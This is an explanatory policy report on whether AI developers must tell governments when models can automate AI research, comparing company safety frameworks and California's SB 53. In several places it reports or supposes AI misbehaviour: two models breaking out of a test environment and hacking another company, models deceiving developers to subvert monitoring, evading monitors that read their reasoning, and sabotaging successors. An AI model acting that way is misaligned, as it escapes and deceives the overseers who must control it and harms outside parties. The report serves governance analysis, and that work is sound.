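# Telling governments when AI can automate AI research: duties, proposals and whether they give states time and power to act

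## Why would a government need to be told that AI can do AI research?

Research automation is the use of AI models to do the work of the people who build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies train the most capable models. Laws call such companies frontier developers and identify them by the computing power they use, sometimes also by revenue. These companies now hand much of their research to models they have already built, and several watch for a research automation threshold, a stated level at which a model can do, or greatly speed up, the work of an AI researcher. Lawmakers and researchers are debating whether a company whose model reaches that level should have to tell a government. The case for such a duty starts from the fact that companies use their best models in private first, so a company could build up a large lead before anyone else noticed.

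### What AI researchers do, and what models have taken over

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the computers and overseeing the training run, the long computation (three months or more for the largest models) in which a model learns from data. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. OpenAI uses a finer scheme from the research group Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate. Much of the daily work is unglamorous. Someone thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, compares them, and tries the change at a larger scale if it helped.

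AI models took over the coding first. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, merged into its codebase. Models now run experiments too. Anthropic describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety by proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings. The agents did far better than two human researchers who had spent about a week on the problem. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

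OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its coding agents produce. Automation therefore comes in degrees. OpenAI distinguishes a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, from an automated researcher that could advance the field under supervision. Recursive self-improvement in its full sense goes further than both, with a model designing and training its own successor without any human contribution. Companies use the term loosely, and some apply it to any help a model gives in building the next one.

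### Why the first signs would stay inside the company

An AI company's staff can use a new model as soon as it works, but testing it and preparing it for customers takes longer. Anthropic's chart of code output per person, for example, marks the start of internal access to its Mythos Preview model separately from the model's release. Some models are never released. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

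Research automation depends on internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model within the company, before release or without any release. A company can have a model write code and run experiments without selling it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "substantial automation could occur without external visibility". Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Clark, who co-founded Anthropic.

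They worry about a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research, and do it faster, producing still better models that the company then uses for research. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model in its research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Frontier developers employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models match human experts at roughly today's running costs, a single developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. If the loop is strong enough, it leads to what they call an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress that would otherwise take years happens in months or less.

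A lead could grow quickly under those conditions. In an invented example, one developer is three months ahead of another when AI begins to make its research four times as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. Six months later, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the rival half a year, so the gap has widened from three months to twenty-one. Nothing would oblige the leader to show customers anything newer than last year's model during those six months, and outsiders would have little else by which to judge its progress. Favaro and Clark, writing about how hard it would be to verify a pause in AI development, point out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos because they use general-purpose inputs.

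A lead becomes destabilizing when it is large enough to upset the balance between companies, between states, or between a company and its own government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that studied the subject in August 2026, warns that a widening gap between a company's internal and public models could give the company great economic power, or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think the rest. They add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might strike first.

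Neither better security nor a well-behaved model gives anyone outside the company a say in how it uses its advantage. Protection against theft is worth having because it stops a foreign intelligence service or a rival company from copying the model, but it also preserves the company's lead. A model that reliably does what its developer wants is less likely to escape or to sabotage its successors, but it leaves the developer holding a very powerful and obedient tool. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) accordingly treats disclosure to governments and protection against theft as two separate measures. Governments have other reasons to want to know when AI research is automated, including the risk that people lose oversight of models that build models, or that new cyber and biological threats arrive before the defenses do. Security and good behavior help a good deal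 with those risks.

### Publishing, notifying, inspecting, permitting

People who discuss a remedy often run together four different arrangements.

Companies can publish what they know. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to releasing more detail on how AI tools have sped up its own work, and OpenAI holds that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. But foreign governments and competitors can read whatever is published, so companies leave things out. IFP generally favors public disclosure on this subject but accepts that some particularly sensitive information should perhaps go only to the US government.

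Notification is a developer's report to a government body that a threshold has been crossed or is near. It can be confidential, so it can include information a company would not publish. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* contains an early version of the proposal, under which developers should rapidly tell the governments of the countries where they are based about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or escalate through AI-accelerated research. Because the trigger is a dangerous capability that the research has produced, a company could automate much of its research before it found one and had to report it.

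A notice also contains only what the developer knows and chooses to write, whereas an inspection lets officials or outside auditors check for themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies might evaluate models before a company uses them internally, or might be based permanently inside certain companies. They compare this to US nuclear regulation and bank supervision.

Requiring permission goes further again, because the developer has to wait for an answer, whereas a developer that only has to notify the government may carry on while officials read the notice. Something close to a permission requirement occurred in the United States in mid-2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan noted that the government did this with few rules and little transparency.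 A power over releases does not by itself cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces in full. The signatories wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

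The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. A tally that Mowshowitz quotes, based on LinkedIn headcounts, puts the signatories at only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, with senior people over-represented. IFP observes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing AI development, but much weaker evidence that they will need it.

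The letter does not ask for a duty to notify, but pacing would depend on something like one, because nobody can slow an activity at the right moment without knowing how far it has gone. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote that the place to start is stronger domestic transparency about training, internal use and the pace of progress. IFP turns the vague word "pacing" into a conditional plan to specify in advance which automated research would pose severe risks, and to encourage any company that exceeds that threshold to move people and computers toward safety work or toward spreading existing AI. The plan requires someone to report when a company has crossed the threshold.

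AI developers themselves say that automated AI research is near. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its "research intern" goal and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same weekend, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic said that month that Claude now led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Clark (2026) had already written in May, in *Import AI 455*, that he believed AI research would be automated from end to end and that he was not sure society was ready. He said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to hear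 about the subject early.

### Automation without acceleration

Even if all of this is true, AI progress might not speed up much. IFP allows that even full automation may only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. One reason is that ideas get harder to find. In many fields, researchers have needed more and more labor to sustain the same rate of progress. Another is that experiments need computing power, and a million automated researchers would have to share the machines that a few thousand people share now. Chan and colleagues list both frictions, but they also ask the reader to imagine a company with only a tenth of its researchers, where progress would surely slow dramatically. The comparison suggests that adding researchers would speed progress up, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a company with unlimited staff would lack the spare computers that an understaffed one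 has.

Under a related limit that engineers call Amdahl's law, the part of a process that nobody can speed up caps the speed of the whole. If half the time in a research cycle goes to training runs that cannot be shortened, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this limit, since people there cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that models have helped to build their successors for years. He said past attempts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

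Measurements so far do not settle the question. Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, cites Anthropic's estimate that AI had multiplied its overall research progress by "well short of" two. The METR note includes a guess that the figure could reach two within about a year. Sources disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to reach that figure. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold acceleration of research labor would be enough.

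Extensive automation of AI research is well documented, but a resulting acceleration in progress is not. This gap in the evidence is a weak reason to stop anyone's work but a fairly good reason for reporting. Companies hold the facts that would settle the disagreement, such as how they divide computing power between experiments and automated researchers, and outside testers mostly see what the companies release. A notice would be little burden if progress stayed on trend, and if progress accelerated, a government that had waited for public evidence would get it late.

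Even so, a notice is only useful if it leaves enough time to act. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so a report sent on the day a company crosses the threshold may come too late for an unprepared government, and a report that the threshold is near may be much more useful. The notice also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. A technical office might understand it immediately but have no authority to do more than pass it on. IFP judges that only elected political leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a response across agencies, companies and markets, and that the US government lacks the institutions to keep them informed.

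## What have developers promised to tell governments?

AI companies make most of their promises about dangerous capabilities in safety frameworks, published documents that list the capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when they appear. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish such frameworks. Signatories could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, but they were supposed to share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate.

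This promise is the closest the industry has come to a common commitment to inform governments, but it is loose. It covers the details of how a company runs its framework, and each company decides what is appropriate. It does not require a company to report on the day a model crosses a threshold. Any firmer commitment has to come from the companies' own frameworks.

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most here, because all three define a research automation threshold. The frameworks that Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) published in 2025 did not include one. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Microsoft's 2025 framework tracked a wider capability than research automation, which the company called advanced autonomy.

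### Three companies, three thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this by either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

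The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July 8 has a single threshold that a model can reach in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automated research as a plausible main cause and even greater acceleration likely to follow. Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling researchers' output. If computing power and algorithms together normally improved models ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold.

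Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration threshold once it has helped to produce AI progress that is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation threshold if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, for about the same total cost.

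Companies at the same stage could get different results from these definitions. If AI tripled the pace of progress at all three, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, OpenAI would not yet have met its speed test, and Google would have to decide whether a tripling was substantial. A government that heard from only one company might wrongly conclude that it was ahead of the others.

A model that could do all of a company's research, but at ten times the cost of its staff, would fail Anthropic's substitution test and presumably Google's. A rich company might pay that price anyway, or expect it to fall within months, so a government worried about a destabilizing lead would want to know about such a model.

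Tests based on speed also tend to be met late. OpenAI calls its speed test a "lagging indicator". In its example, the time needed for a generation of improvement shrinks to four weeks. A company that waited three months to be sure the pace would last would then be about three generations further on when it declared the threshold crossed. Google's acceleration threshold can likewise be met only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's definition is better in this respect because it also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed.

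Anthropic introduced a new version of its definition in February 2026 and revised it in April and again in July. Under the July revision, progress does not count as dramatically accelerated if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles keep the overall pace constant or slowing. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means that a company could automate much of its research without reaching the threshold, as long as people still did some of the work and progress stayed on trend.

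### Anthropic drops its government notice

Anthropic once had the plainest notice clause of the three. In its 2024 policy, it promised to tell the US government when a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 Standard, the company's default set of safeguards. The May 2025 version kept the promise, stating that Anthropic "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" in that case. Anthropic could avoid this duty only by changing the policy, but the clause had no deadline and let the company choose which part of the government to tell.

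The promise indirectly covered research automation. Anthropic's list of capabilities that required stronger safeguards included the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A higher threshold covered a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress in one. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under that rule, a government could have received notice while the evidence was still uncertain, when it would have had the most time to prepare.

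However, capabilities other than automating AI research could trigger the same notice. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would also need more than baseline safeguards, and Anthropic did not promise to tell the government which capability had prompted a notice. If officials had already heard that one model needed extra protection because of biological risks, they might have learned nothing new when a later model began to automate research.

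In a footnote to the same document, Anthropic said that if it kept training an unreleased model, or gave only limited access to it, it would "likely" share the details of its tests with a US government body instead of publishing them. This was only an expectation, but it covered the models that outsiders would know least about.

Neither passage is in the current policy. Anthropic probably removed them in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document, though its change log has no entry about either. The threshold for an entry-level researcher is gone too. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model was below that threshold, but that confirming this was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company liked.

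Anthropic previously promised to give notice, but now promises to publish its analysis of the risks. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public, whether from automated research or from a model acting against its developer's wishes, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also publishes a broader Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover at least any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

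This is better for governments than the old clause in some respects, because it sets a deadline, requires the analysis to address research automation specifically, and lets officials in every country read it. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its own determination, and the company has no time limit for making one after a model comes into use. Anthropic may also redact its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, and details showing how fast its research is moving are likely to be among the most sensitive.

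At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. If a model has crossed the research automation threshold and the public version omits information that an outside expert would need, Anthropic must also give a nearly complete version to one or more external reviewers and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy does not provide for giving that version to a government. Anthropic's plan for automated research does not include briefing officials either, although its plan for new biological and chemical weapons includes telling policymakers about the most worrying threats. The omission is odd, because Anthropic's reasons for the research threshold include "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

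Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. The promise applies if Anthropic has a model over the threshold, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment does not include telling governments about the lead.

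The company may have more duties to governments than its policy lists, because it covers legal duties, such as those in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in separate documents.

### Google DeepMind keeps a conditional aim

Google DeepMind's clause on informing governments has changed little. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) said it aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its critical thresholds and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that, under the next version, from September 2025, Google "will" share such information. That is firmer than the "aim to" in the February 2025 and April 2026 versions. The April 2026 version also adds that a report may contain facts about the model, test results and plans for reducing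 the risk.

Both of Google's research thresholds are critical thresholds, so the clause covers research automation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the concern as models that could accelerate AI research "to potentially destabilizing levels". After a model crosses a threshold, Google must also judge that the risk is material and remains unmitigated, and that telling the authorities would help to make frontier AI safer. Even then, the company only aims to share information, subject to confidentiality and to concerns about proprietary material. It sets no deadline and names no authority or country.

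The word "unmitigated" narrows the promise most. Google's mitigations for these thresholds are security measures against theft and controls on how people and models use the system, such as monitoring and limits on what a model can do. If a Google model fully automated the company's AI research, and Google guarded it well and found that it behaved as intended, Google could reasonably consider the risk mitigated and not tell governments, however large its lead.

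Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical thresholds, so that it can prepare before a model reaches the critical ones. Reaching an alert threshold leads to an internal response plan, with outside experts involved "as needed". Google has tied the government notice only to the critical threshold, though tying it to the alert threshold would give officials more time.

Google still uses the framework, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, from October 2026, includes an assessment under it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomed several of the April changes. But it criticized Google for relying on its own judgment and for not specifying who decides what, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

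### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks and treats research automation very differently in each. The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the older one remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

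OpenAI tracks three categories in its *Preparedness Framework*: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement was part of a broader category, model autonomy, until 2025. OpenAI then separated the two because it saw self-improvement as a distinct danger, "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". If self-improvement reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security controls, and at the Critical threshold it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

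Those consequences do not include telling a government. The section on transparency covers publication, outside testing and expert opinions, and US officials appear elsewhere in the document mainly as advisers, for instance on nuclear risks. OpenAI also ties its public disclosures to "major deployments", and in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* it promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. Unlike its publication rules, its testing rules also cover significant agents that it uses only internally. OpenAI could therefore find that an internal research agent had reached the High level and publish nothing until it released something, without breaking its framework.

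The *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement is no longer a separate category but one of several possible causes of loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework also leaves out the speed test and instead defines three tiers by a model's ability and stealth. At the second tier, for example, a model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning.

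That combination suits a danger that comes from the model but fits poorly with one that comes from the company's lead, because a model could make research five times as fast without being good at hiding from its monitors. If the pace lasted, such a model would meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical self-improvement, but it might not reach the second tier for loss of control.

The new framework is also narrower in scope. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Ordinary internal use for research seems to fall outside it, however productive that use is.

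In the new document, OpenAI makes a firm promise to investigate safety incidents, decide whether the law requires it to report them to authorities, and report them by the legal deadline if so. It will also consider whether any other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. But the promise applies only to incidents, and a model does not cause an incident just by becoming able to do a researcher's job. The promise therefore adds nothing on research automation beyond what the law already requires.

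The difference is understandable, because OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet baseline legal requirements and says that the older one covers practices that go further. But the new framework is the one subject to the law, and it has no separate threshold for research automation.

### What the promises are worth

The table sets these promises side by side, including Anthropic's old clause and the two promises of publication.

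| Promise | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Firmness | What can release the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | None; covers details withheld from the public | Trusted parties, including the home government | None | "should" | Its own view of what is appropriate |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (no longer in force) | A model needs more than baseline safeguards | A "relevant" US government body | None | "will" | A change of policy |
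| Anthropic, July 2026 | An internal model poses significantly greater risk than those already analyzed | The public | 30 days after Anthropic's determination | "will" | Its own risk judgment, or a change of policy |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A critical threshold, plus an unmitigated and material public risk | "Appropriate" government authorities | None | "aim to" | Mitigation, confidentiality, or doubt that sharing would help |
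| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A major deployment | The public | With the release | "will" | Keeping the model internal, or redaction |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | An incident that the law makes reportable | The authorities the law specifies | As the law specifies | "will" | The incident falls outside the legal definition |

Of these three companies, only Google DeepMind has a current promise that could lead it to report to a government because a model had crossed a research automation threshold. Its promise is also more heavily qualified than those of the other two.

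In every case the company decides whether the trigger has occurred. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on risk assessments. At OpenAI an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. If these people declared a threshold crossed, they would also hold back their own company. OpenAI would have to stop development at its Critical level, and Google expects the security it recommends for its automation threshold to slow innovation substantially.

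Some evidence suggests that companies do not simply decide in their own favor. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. In February 2026, Anthropic was unsure of its own tests, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Outright concealment would also be difficult at Anthropic, where hundreds of employees see the full Risk Reports and the company has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns. A more likely failure is that a company under pressure interprets a word such as "substantially" or "unmitigated" in its own favor, and nobody outside has the information to object.

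A developer can also change its threshold. OpenAI says it expects to update its framework again before any model reaches the Critical level, so the rules may be different by then. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, and the company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Publication gives governments a chance to notice that a promise has been dropped, but no say in the decision.

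Anthropic explains its 2026 rewrite as a response to competition. It argues that if one careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The argument has force for promises that would set a company back, such as a promise to pause development, but it is much weaker for a promise to notify the government, which does not interrupt the company's work. The main risk to a company in giving notice is what the government might do next, which companies have reason to take seriously after the export controls and delayed releases of mid-2026.

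Voluntary promises have had one lasting effect: they gave legislators something to copy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company would be legally bound by a promise in its framework to notify the government, but not by the same promise in a voluntary policy.

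## What does California's SB 53 make developers report?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The act made safety frameworks mandatory for the largest AI companies. It also gave developers a confidential way to report to the state through the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The act doesn't mention automated AI research, so a company that crosses a research automation threshold has to tell California only if this is covered by reporting duties that legislators designed around disasters.

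### Which companies the law covers

A company is a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Operations used for later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning, count toward the total. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

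Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework and report on the risks of internal use. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts about each frontier model they release. The revenue test for large developers exempts small firms from the extra duties, but it can also exempt companies that automate AI research. A well-funded company that sells nothing could train one of the world's most capable models, use it only to speed up its own research, and have no duty to send California an assessment of the risks.

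The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns of a different weakness in the computing test: a fixed threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but take less computing power to train. Automated research could make this worse, because AI researchers' work includes finding ways to train models with less computing power. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold would still count as a frontier developer, but most of its duties concern its frontier models, and a successor trained with less computing power might not count as one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. The Legislature would decide on any change.

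### What developers must send, and when

SB 53 has three main reporting channels, one of which has a faster version for emergencies.

| Channel | Who must use it | Timing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" the company sets | Cal OES |
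| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A company must describe in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that the framework must cover models used only by employees, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The act sets no particular standard for doing so. Developers may redact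 the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This is the closest thing in the act to a regular notice about what a company is doing in private. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will use a different schedule, which doesn't require the agency's approval. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the act does not specify what information about internal models the summaries should include. A company could therefore comply without saying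 how much of its research its models do.

A critical safety incident can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

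Deception is the only category of incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed. Late amendments narrowed some of the other categories to cases of actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. The report can be brief. Cal OES's form must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. But the act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own researchers use.

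### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Almost every duty that could matter for research automation depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially help to cause the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

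The deaths, injuries or losses must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

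The definition also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage or loss.

### A fast model that harms nobody

Suppose a large frontier developer builds a model that makes its AI research ten times as fast. The model follows instructions, the company guards it well, and nobody gets hurt. The company keeps it for internal use.

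The destabilizing lead that the model gives the company does not fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The lead grows through months of ordinary work, not in a single incident. The model has not helped anyone build a weapon, done anything that would be a crime if a person did it, or escaped control. The shares of the company's rivals might lose billions of dollars in value, but the act excludes that kind of loss.

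The act could be read more broadly, because the definition includes risks from a company's *development* of models, and the eventual disaster could involve a later model. A company doing ten years of research in one might foreseeably build a successor that can help make a biological weapon before the company has adequate safeguards. Faster research would then be a cause of a risk that the act covers. Supporters of this reading could cite the instruction to construe the act liberally, and a legislative finding that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge". But a finding does not create a duty to report, and the broader reading covers faster research only if it could lead to one of the listed disasters, so a company's lead alone would still not be covered.

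The model would not trigger an incident report on either reading, because nothing has gone wrong. If it also began deceiving its monitors, the company might have to report that within 15 days, though its report could leave out the speed-up. California would therefore probably hear about a deceptive model much sooner than about one that only speeds up research.

The summary of internal risks might reveal that a model can automate AI research, depending on the company's framework. If the company treats research automation as a possible source of catastrophic risk, it will assess the new model and must send Cal OES a summary of the assessment. Even then, the company might report only that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, there may be no assessment to summarize. OpenAI's framework under SB 53, for example, has no separate threshold for research automation.

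If a company promised in its framework to tell Cal OES about such a model, the promise would bind it only until it changed the framework. It could do that at any time, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The act's ban on false statements would not help much either. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large frontier developer also may not make them about how it follows its framework. If the company falsely denied in public that its research had sped up, the denial would not obviously be about either subject.

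IFP likewise finds that neither SB 53 nor New York's law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Chan and colleagues say that mandatory reporting in general either covers internal research inadequately or does not specify what companies should measure.

### Who may see the reports

Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must also protect reports on internal use from unauthorized access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The secrecy was a late change, which the Assembly's analysis lists among the amendments of September 2025.

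Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may choose to pass incident reports and certain whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The clause that permits this does not mention summaries of internal risks. The act does not expressly forbid sharing them, but Cal OES would have to reconcile doing so with the need-to-know rule. These summaries therefore have the least clear route to the federal government, although they are the documents most likely to mention research automation.

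Federal rules and contracts could also limit what developers report to California. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. Developers could then comply with that rule instead, even if it did not require them to report anything to California. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required secrecy about a research project, the developer might not have to report on it to the state.

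From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblowers. Neither report has to include anything from the summaries of internal risks, so legislators who read both might still not know whether any company had told the state about automated research.

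### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum was $10 million before the late amendments, according to the Assembly's analysis. For any company that qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty for one missed report is unlikely to worry a company that expects automated research to put it far ahead. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

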